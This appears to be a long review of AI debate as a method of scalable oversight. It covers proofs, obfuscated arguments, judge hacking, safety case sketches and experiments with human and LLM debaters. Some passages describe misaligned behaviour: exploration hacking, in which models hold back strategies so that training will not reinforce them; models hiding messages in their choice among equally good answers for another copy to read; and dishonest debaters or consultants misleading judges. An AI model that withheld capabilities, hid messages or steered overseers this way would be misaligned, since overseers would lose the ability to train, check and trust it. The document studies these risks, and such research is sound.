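Other questions leave the judge uncertain until the end. In one example, a lamp is wired to eleven switches and is on if an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A judge who knows the positions of ten switches still knows nothing about the lamp, because the last one could make the number odd or even. A debater who gives the right answer cannot prove it alone in ten turns, and the opponent can refuse to help. Both debaters do best by answering "one half", although the lamp is always either on or off.

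The lamp example shows another gap in the zero-sum argument. The debaters are strict opponents who know the position of every switch, and they have twenty turns between them, more than enough to reveal all eleven. Yet the decisive information can stay hidden, because revealing any single switch does not sway the judge and neither debater can reveal the whole set alone. Debaters can therefore fail to raise facts that matter only in combination, even when all of them know those facts.

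A more suspicious judge would do better in both examples by asking why a debater who called the roof unsound never named one imperfect part, or why a debater would not reveal the last switch after the opponent had revealed the other ten. But inferring something from a debater's silence is safe only if the debater certainly knew the missing fact and would have gained by revealing it. Dye's model shows how much weaker the inference becomes when the debater may not know.

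A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's turns. Suppose an unlikely problem would invalidate the right answer, but an equally unlikely fact cancels the problem. Neither affects the judge's estimate until the dishonest debater reveals the problem, and the honest debater must then spend a turn revealing the fact that cancels it. In a harsher version, each such objection takes several turns to answer, and the honest debater may run out of time before raising every relevant point.

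Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to detect some failures. If speaking second gives a debater a large advantage, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. An overseer could run the same debate in both orders and compare the results. But the test can miss serious errors. In the roof and lamp examples, optimal debaters leave the judge with the same wrong belief whichever speaks first.

The model gives better results when each fact is separate evidence for or against a claim. The judge can then measure the strength of each fact in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour) and add up these strengths. Each debater reveals their strongest evidence first, and the debate's error depends on the difference between the evidence the two sides have left unraised. The judge can also put an upper limit on how much this evidence could matter, because no unraised fact can be stronger than the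 last one the same side presented.

For example, suppose that 30 facts bear on a claim and the debaters have revealed ten each, ending with points of strength 0.1. The ten remaining facts can change the log-odds by at most 1. If the judge finished at 90 percent, hearing everything would leave the probability between about 77 and 96 percent. This is the model's most optimistic result about omissions, because it bounds the effect of the unrevealed evidence. But it requires the judge to know how many relevant facts exist and how strong each point is, and it assumes that the debaters have overlooked nothing. The bound is also useless when there are very many weak facts. With 10,000 facts, the remaining ones could change the log-odds by up to 998, enough to allow almost any probability. This is a version of Irving and colleagues' worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence.

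Debate also works well on questions where a few features matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey let each argument reveal only one binary digit of a feature, and suppose that each feature on the list has at most half the influence of the one before it. The maximum error then shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer. If *L* is the most that the right answer can vary between possible worlds, the error is at most *L*/16 after 16 rounds and *L*/1,024 after 100. The debaters can leave out nearly everything and still bring the judge close to the truth. An overseer who relies on this result needs some reason to believe that the omitted features matter less than the ones revealed.

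These guarantees also require the contest to stay zero-sum, because debaters who can both win may collude, as Irving and colleagues feared. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with incomplete knowledge as a possible extension but do not analyse them, so their results do not cover issues that neither debater has noticed.

Feature debates are probably harder than real ones in one respect, because their debaters can reveal only individual features, while real debaters can make broad claims and challenge each other's. In Kovařík and Carey's example, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is the collar of a white cat. They keep narrowing the dispute until it depends on the colour of a single pixel, which the judge then checks. A debater might similarly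 establish that all eleven parts of the roof are perfect by claiming it and challenging the opponent to name one that is not. The complexity theorems about AI debate build on this kind of narrowing.

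## Proofs about AI debate and what they assume

Computer scientists have proved that a weak judge who watches two strong debaters and checks a single small point can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Their proofs differ mainly in what they assume about the debater whose job is to object.

### Following one disputed step

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen, so Alice must say how many of her seven primes fall in each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice then splits that half in two and claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13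 to 16. Bob again disputes the second figure. After two more rounds, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

Each round halves the disputed range, so a debate about the first million numbers would take only about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use a larger version of this example to illustrate their main theorem. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such an algorithm can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system supplies solutions for it to check, it can handle the larger class NP. A debate about a question *q* goes further by asking whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and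 so on until *H* accepts her case:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

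The judge in the prime example never tests a number from 1 to 8. Skipping these numbers is safe because Alice's two figures have to add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the figures is wrong too, and Bob can win by disputing it. If all her figures are right, Bob can only dispute a true one, and Alice will pass the final test. The judge does not learn whether the undisputed figure is true, since Alice could have lied about both halves and Bob needs to dispute only one lie to win.

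But Bob has to know which half is wrong. If he guessed in every round, he would reach the number 15 only one time in sixteen, and the rest of the time Alice would win with a false total. Over 20 rounds, his chance would be about one in a million. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

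A newer result about the judge's workload relies on the same assumption. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out the output of every gate in a computation built from two-input logic gates. Bob then points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to see where Bob is pointing and three more to check that gate. More generally, they prove that for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

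This is encouraging if human time is the scarce resource. But the measure does not count the work of the debaters, who may produce a transcript far longer than the part the judge reads. The judge who reads 23 bits also has no protection if Bob points to the wrong gate.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

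Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors other than itself, and supports this with a quick test that detects such numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this with two claims, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to learn something about where the factors lie. Repeating this would amount to factoring the number, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers.

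The judge cannot rule against a debater just because the opponent says "there is a mistake in there somewhere", since a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest proof. Checking steps at random does not help much either. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, a judge who checks a thousand of them has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, and otherwise cannot tell the argument from a sound one.

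Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the short proof would be easy to find but a missing factor would not, so only the failure to find a mistake is strong evidence. As in Dye's model, the judge first has to know what the silent party would have noticed. Barnes and Christiano could not find a reliable way to establish this in the physics problems they studied. Their honest arguments were also long, with around 30 steps in less than half of each, and a judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure about a step to favour the honest side.

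Obfuscated arguments are also easy to construct. A debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If the answer is false, about five of the first ten claims will be false too, and the debater can use the claims to support the answer without knowing which ones are false.

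The flaw in an obfuscated argument is an unusual kind of unraised issue, because the honest debater knows it exists and can tell the judge so, but cannot identify it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish a claim only if its supporting argument is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. For example, long experience may justify an expert's 90 percent confidence even if the expert cannot break the reasons into steps that a layperson could check.

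### Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more, but the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps a human could judge. For example, a programmer defending software would have to document it thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that a human then needs to judge only one step, but that the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole argument. If every claim rests on ten others for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom.

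*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the objecting debater has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and they break that claim down in the same way until they reach one that a human can judge. The larger Bob's error, the more Alice earns, provided she was right about its direction.

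Suppose Alice offers ten supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 10 percent chance of being false and that the conclusion is certainly false. Whichever claim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the tactic in the next round, he is off by about one point, and she gains almost nothing. Alice loses if she cannot find an error in Bob's estimates, whereas the older protocol made Bob lose if he could not find the flaw in her argument.

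The proof of soundness (that a dishonest Alice cannot profit) shows that Bob can repeatedly play against Alice and adjust his probabilities until she cannot tell them from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, and the bound on how much more contains a factor that is already about a billion for ten claims per round. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a false answer to a particular question may still get through.

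An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend too delicately on any small set of claims. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would have at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to be correct, ρ is 100. A 1 percent risk at each step could then mean that one step is always wrong, and the conclusion with it. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first definition of stability was flawed and left an error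 in their main theorem, which they corrected in 2026.)

If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol favours Bob whether or not she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. By the reasoning of Elasky and colleagues, rejecting a right answer is also less harmful in training than accepting a wrong one. But the loss of usefulness could be large in fields where one bad step ruins an argument, as in a long mathematical proof that no computer has checked.

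Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice now gives an answer to each of her smaller claims. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to a few errors, in which case she loses, or picks a claim at random for further debate. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her view, when no majority does. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so a random choice among them exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 of the 99, a single false paper could overturn her majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so he instead shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

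In a debate with three such levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate about 190 times would catch a false answer with 95 percent probability, while checking every claim would mean judging nearly a million. Bob must know where the flaw is in the PSPACE proof, but he does not have to here. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

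A second debater may be unnecessary when an argument is stable. Li and colleagues describe 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that gives proofs with a single AI system for some computations, including those that still produce the right result when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs on unstable arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Doing much better would require further knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

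Random choice finds a false claim only if it is on Alice's list. The proof by Li and colleagues requires that the smaller claims settle the larger one and that people can easily check that they do. In the dispute over the leaking roof, Alice might argue that the work was careless because the nails were badly placed and there was no storm. Both claims could be true, and Bob could test them without learning that the manufacturer had recalled the tiles. The judge would have to reject the argument for ignoring other causes. As a partial remedy for such misleading arguments, Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything said in that round. They did this so that an honest debater could attack the inference instead of the individual claims, but that debater still has to notice what the inference leaves out.

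### Judges who make predictable mistakes

The proofs assume that the human correctly judges the last small claim the debaters reach. Asking the human several times can average out random mistakes, but a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards systematic ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking and show that it could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that diverse juries might help, but a larger jury doesn't protect against a bias its members share. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge in practice too, unless developers restrict what they can do.

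*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why assuming that the judge is wrong on only a small fraction of questions is not enough to repair the proofs. Suppose people misjudge 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters might bring nearly every debate to a question in that 1 percent, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time.

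The post proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions making up at most, say, 1 percent of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge made that many mistakes, wherever they fell. One reader objected that all the judgements relevant to a narrow question might fit within Bob's 1 percent, so Alice could never win. They also asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answer. A reply suggested raising the allowance until debate stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but this would not base the allowance on how often judges are wrong.

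*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds human error into the proof. A person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim and accepts the claim only after enough checks succeed. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. For example, a conference organiser could test a schedule for conflicts by picking one requirement at random and comparing it with the room and speaker records. If the schedule breaks at least one of its *J* requirements, the check finds a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but do not count as evidence.

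More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one. If each check exposes a false claim 20 percent of the time, 14 checks reduce the chance of accepting it to about 4 percent. If the person also fails a true claim in 2 percent of checks, only about 75 percent of true claims will pass all 14. The organiser's checks also cover only the requirements on the list. If nobody wrote down that one speaker needs a room with wheelchair access, the schedule can pass every check and still be unusable.

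### What must hold outside the mathematics

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else would have to be true for a proof about debate to support one. They imagine an AI company using a debate-trained system for its own research. The company would have to show that

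- training has made the system good at the debate game;
- a system that is good at the game gives correct answers nearly all the time;
- its error rate will not rise during use, because training continues; and
- the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems mostly concern the second of these claims, and even there they depend on stable arguments and reliable human judgement.

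The first claim bears most directly on unraised issues. A theorem describes debaters who play their best strategies, but training has to find those strategies. If Bob never tries a certain objection during training, he never receives a reward for it and may never learn to use it. In its own version of the sketch, UK AISI is most concerned about a deliberate form of this called exploration hacking, in which models avoid trying successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, a model might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The debate theorems do not cover such models because they assume that each debater is trying to win.

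UK AISI therefore wants "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If he soon starts winning much more often, the earlier training had left good objections unused. If he does not, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, though the extra training could miss the same objections. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees and calls this a major gap. Even a cooperative model may have learned to recognise a bad answer by pattern without being able to argue explicitly why it is bad.

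The fourth claim restricts where a company could use the system. In the sketch, one copy of the model advises researchers but cannot run code, while another runs experiments in a data centre that has no outside connection and is regularly reset by the company. The company excludes questions that involve value judgements, partly because people are more likely to make systematic errors about them. These limits make a few wrong answers tolerable, but they do not make a debater more likely to mention a problem nobody asked about.

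### When many answers are correct

A perfect debate about whether an answer is correct would not settle why the system chose it over other correct answers. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call the choices that correctness leaves open free parameters. Suppose thousands of homeowners ask an AI system to recommend a good roofer. Each town has several equally good ones, and the system always names the one that belongs to a particular company. Every recommendation would survive a debate about the roofer's quality, and the favouritism would show only in the pattern across recommendations. A system can also hide messages in these choices. It can encode ten bits of information by picking among 1,024 equally good versions of a program, perhaps for another copy of itself to read.

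In Pfau and Irving's own example, which is closer to an ordinary omission, an AI system gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently leaves out things they have overlooked. A commenter on the post objected that this advice is not really among the best answers. If people would recognise the problem once someone pointed it out, they would prefer advice that mentioned it, so a debate that compared the two answers could penalise the omission. That would make this a problem of exploration again, because a debater would have to learn to point out the omission. The reply was that this does not help when the problem is hard to explain, or when the harm builds up over many steps that each look acceptable.

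For these cases Pfau and Irving propose a different game. Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" answers, and Alice then answers. Alice wins if the test does not flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged answer that is about as good. Because Alice does not know the test, she has to vary her choices among good answers instead of always serving the same hidden purpose. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random from all the high-scoring answers.

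This gives a fairly weak guarantee. If every harmful answer has a similarly good harmless one close to it, at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless. The commenter doubted that the approach could ever reduce the harmful share from half to nearly zero. He or she also pointed out that Bob might choose a test that flags harmless answers, which would reward Alice for giving harmful ones. The authors replied that harmful answers are probably a small minority of the good ones, so choosing at random would usually avoid them. They also argued that a system forced to vary its answers would find it hard to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks, even if some answers were still harmful.

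## Experiments in which debaters see evidence the judge cannot

A court that depends on the parties for its facts does not see the records they leave out. In a hidden-evidence experiment, debaters study a document or an image, and the judge sees little or nothing beyond the parts they choose to show. The researchers have the whole source and know the right answer, so after a wrong verdict they can look for evidence the debaters left out.

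### Short exchanges about long stories

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and readers who only skim them often choose the wrong answer. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could run to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

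The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the story. At different times they worked with the story alone, with the story and the writers' quotations, or with the story, quotations and arguments. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68 percent of the time with the story alone, 73 percent with quotations and 72 percent with quotations and arguments. The selected quotations improved accuracy but adding arguments did not, and the pattern was similar on the other questions.

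These writers had not seen the opposing argument, so they could not point out what it left out. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw the story and all the quotations were right 75 percent of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72 percent of the time, a difference that could be chance. The writers of the counter-arguments had done what they were asked, since at least 85 percent of the counter-arguments that the researchers checked clearly answered the opposing argument.

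Neither experiment closely resembles a court that depends on the parties, because a judge who distrusted both writers could search the story. A quarter of the judges surveyed after the single-turn experiment said they mistrusted the arguments.

### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant, arguing alone, had twice as much space. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

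Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant, both before and after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They collected the consultancies later than the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants.

The researchers published transcripts of one question under both procedures. The question was about a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme, which was the right answer. In the debate, the debater with the right answer quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99 percent sure.

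The consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant had copied out the lines in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but not the later passage about the car. When the judge asked what an opponent would cite, the consultant mentioned only the Cubans' arrest and called the other answer a "tough sell". The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, suspected that something was missing, and still chose the wrong answer.

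Another judge did get the truth from a consultant. The story was about "changelings", people with surgically adapted bodies, and the consultant claimed that the main benefit of becoming one was superhuman powers. One of the consultant's quotations broke off after a statement that the advantages of changeling bodies were greater on stranger planets. The interface numbered the words of each quotation, so the judge could see the gaps and kept asking for the missing text. The missing text described a law that let convicts serve one year as a changeling in place of five in custody, which supported the other answer. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical. It also depended on the consultant having quoted something nearby, because a judge has no reason to ask for more of a passage that nobody has mentioned.

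When GPT-4, then a leading AI model, replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. The AI debaters quoted little, and 35 percent of what they did quote repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at deceiving judges as a consultant, which left less for an opponent to expose. When arguing for the wrong answer, it misled judges only 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants.

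### AI debaters with verified quotations

The result changed with stronger AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models write 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater had at most 150 words per round, and a consultant had 300.

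| Judge, without access to the story | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive increased the AI judge's accuracy, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Making consultants more persuasive reduced accuracy, because it helped the dishonest ones more. Khan and colleagues note that the models' earlier training favoured honesty, so a model practised at deception might behave differently.

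These results also help explain why the 2022 experiments found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate helped even with a fixed number of rounds, and human judges were just as accurate when they read a finished transcript as when they could ask questions. Hiding the story from judges is therefore the most likely of the three explanations, though the debaters and judges also differed between experiments.

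An opponent could help the judge by rebutting false claims or by presenting evidence for the other answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives some idea of how much each contributes by comparing debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate replies to the other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5 percent of the time with one consultant, 82.2 percent with two and 82.5 percent with debaters. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 percent. Nearly all of debate's improvement over a single consultant on easier questions, and more than half of it on harder ones, came from reading a case for each answer.

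### How many mistakes came from missing evidence

Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts and labelled their causes, as did Khan and colleagues. The relevant label applies to debates in which the side with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story, and to consultancies in which the judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Multiplying the share of wrong verdicts with this label by the overall error rate gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong at least partly for this reason.

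| Experiment and procedure | Wrong verdicts | Share of these with key evidence missing | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debate | 16% | 46% | 7% |
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy | 26% | 52% | 14% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 12% | 67% | 8% |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 22% | 74% | 16% |

The consultancy figures leave out honest consultants who failed to quote the passage that would have proved them right. Including them raises the last column to about 19 percent in both experiments. An opponent therefore seems to have prevented more than half of the errors involving missing evidence. However, the consultancy rates would be lower if half of the consultants had not been told to defend the wrong answer.

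The omissions that remained in debate had a different cause. The debater with the right answer could read the story and had an incentive to quote the decisive passage, but did not find it or did not see its value. Khan and colleagues describe debates in which a line in the story plainly disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation.

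Some wrong verdicts had causes other than omission. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 38 percent of the mistaken debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and missed or misread something in 25 percent of those in Khan and colleagues'. A mistake could have several labels, so these percentages overlap with those in the table. In 26 percent of Khan and colleagues' mistaken debates, the right answer was difficult to show with quotations.

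The labels depend partly on the judgement of researchers who read transcripts of the failed debates, many of them produced by the researchers' own participants. The researchers did not search the successful debates for missing evidence. Judges in those debates may often have reached the right answer without hearing the best reason for it, so important passages probably went unquoted more often than the table suggests.

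Many of the judges' errors do not look like blind spots. Several people judged each question in Khan and colleagues' study, and combining up to six of their verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. If the debates had reliably left judges without the information they needed to answer certain questions, most judges would have got those questions wrong and pooling verdicts would not have helped much. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected careless judging or weak debating.

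### What limits on length and quotation did

Character limits do not seem to have been the main reason for the omissions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8 percent of an average story in each round. They used 362 of the 500 characters allowed for quotation per round, and whole debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. They came closer to the overall limit, using 1,319 of 1,500 characters. In pilot trials, debaters did not always use higher limits, and lower limits sometimes made a complete argument difficult.

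Judges also cut off evidence by stopping early. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they decided after one round, and in another 8 percent they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds, so the other side could not respond. The scoring system may have encouraged this because it deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round, although a judge who was 90 percent confident would still gain from a round that raised their confidence to 92 percent. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

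But adding rounds for everyone did not help. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges, the strongest judge did about as well at any length, and weaker ones got worse after the second round. In the self-play experiment, judges were likewise as accurate after one turn as after two. Extra rounds are of little use to a debater who has not found the right passage, and they give the dishonest side more opportunity to persuade. They did improve accuracy in consultancies, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

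Length can also sway a judge. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Right and wrong arguments were equally long on average, so favouring longer ones would not help a judge identify the right answer. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits because they found a similar bias in AI judges.

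Allowing AI debaters to quote the story affected the judge's accuracy more than limiting their quotations did. When Khan and colleagues allowed only arguments, accuracy fell because the dishonest side could invent events. Accuracy was highest when they allowed only quotations. But verifying a quotation shows only that the sentence is in the story, not what comes after it. The consultant in the Pashkov case, for example, misled the judge with a genuine remark.

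### Choosing pieces of an image

In experiments with images, debaters make no arguments and only choose which evidence the judge sees. In 2018 Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the six pixels, it was right 88.9 percent of the time. But the experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether a single debater choosing all six would have done as well.

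An improved version from 2026 makes that comparison. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. The images are digits, clothing, or small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each set also has an altered version without the simple statistical differences that make some classes easy to tell apart. The advocates are search programs that find the cells that will most affect the judge.

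In a consultancy, the program names a class, such as "seven", and reveals the four cells that best support it. In a debate, a proposer names a class, then splits the four reveals with an opponent, either two each or one at a time in turn. In the simplest version, the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's. The proposer's goal is to convince the judge, whether or not its class is correct, so it names whichever class it can best defend. The main measure is how often that class is correct.

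The experimenters controlled the advocates' capability by making them choose at random from a larger or smaller pool of their best options. The most capable consultant always shows the best of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells, a weaker one might pick from the best thousand, and the weakest picks from all of them. Since the weakest consultant cannot control what the judge sees, its best strategy is to name the class the judge would favour on average across every possible set. This gives a baseline that requires no skill in selecting evidence.

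The table gives the percentage of images for which the proposer named the true class. The advocates are at full capability, and the judge was trained only on random cells and receives no further training.

| Images | Averaging over random cells | Consultancy | Debate, one cell at a time | A network that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Clothing, altered version | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
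| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultant became more capable, dropping by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points from the weakest consultant to the strongest across the six sets of images. A strong consultant can find four unusual cells that convince the judge of something false. Accuracy in debate stayed roughly flat, because an opponent who chooses half of the cells can usually spoil such a selection. Khan and colleagues found a similar effect with persuasive consultants, but this setting involved no rhetoric.

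Yet debate barely improved on averaging over random cells. Its advantage was at most 2.9 points, even at the best capability level for each set of images. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mostly prevented the proposer from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and did little to bring out better evidence. Debate could have done much better, because an adviser trying to help could nearly always find four cells from which the judge would do about as well as a network that saw everything.

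Random evidence is an unusually strong baseline here, because almost any part of a digit carries some information about which digit it is. A few random lines from a novel seldom answer a question about the plot, so debate may add more when relevant evidence is rare.

The experimenters also trained judges on the evidence that each procedure produced, giving them the true class each time. Each procedure could test 1,296 possible selections per image. When the judge also saw the proposer's claim, consultancy reached 94.4 percent on digits and the best debate reached 94.1 percent. On the altered clothing images, the best debate led by less than one point. The judges had learned to believe most claims but penalise the kinds of lie they could detect, which removed much of the opponent's advantage.

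This training, like the feedback in the market experiments, requires known answers, which an overseer will not have for the questions that most need a debate. A judge without such feedback is more like the fixed judge, which a capable consultant could mislead.

The experimenters also let advocates attach a one-bit signal to each cell, as a minimal form of argument. Advocates used the signals and judges responded to them, but accuracy hardly changed. The signals mostly repeated the claim the judge had already seen.

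### When both sides name the same answer

An opponent who only criticises never has to defend an alternative and may make the judge too doubtful of a sound answer. In another version of the 2026 experiment, the opponent therefore also names a class, right after the proposer does. The proposer's score is the judge's confidence in the proposer's class minus its confidence in the opponent's.

Suppose the image is clearly a seven and the proposer says so. Any other answer would lose, so the opponent also says seven. The proposer's score is the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer minus the judge's confidence in the opponent's. Because the answers are the same, the score is zero whichever cells they reveal, and neither side gains by showing the judge a useful cell.

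In the digit experiments where the judge saw only the cells, when each side revealed two cells, the proposer named the right digit about 94 percent of the time, but the judge identified only 58 percent of digits correctly, slightly worse than with random cells. The debaters saw the whole image and usually had the right answer, but the contest gave them no reason to explain it. Similarly, if the lawyers in the roof case both blamed careless work, neither would need to call the roofer as a witness.

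Under the suggested remedy, the opponent names a class only after all four cells are visible. The proposer then has to reveal cells that make its answer stronger than any rival the opponent might choose. This raised the judge's accuracy to 88 percent, although the proposer's accuracy fell from 94 to 88 percent.

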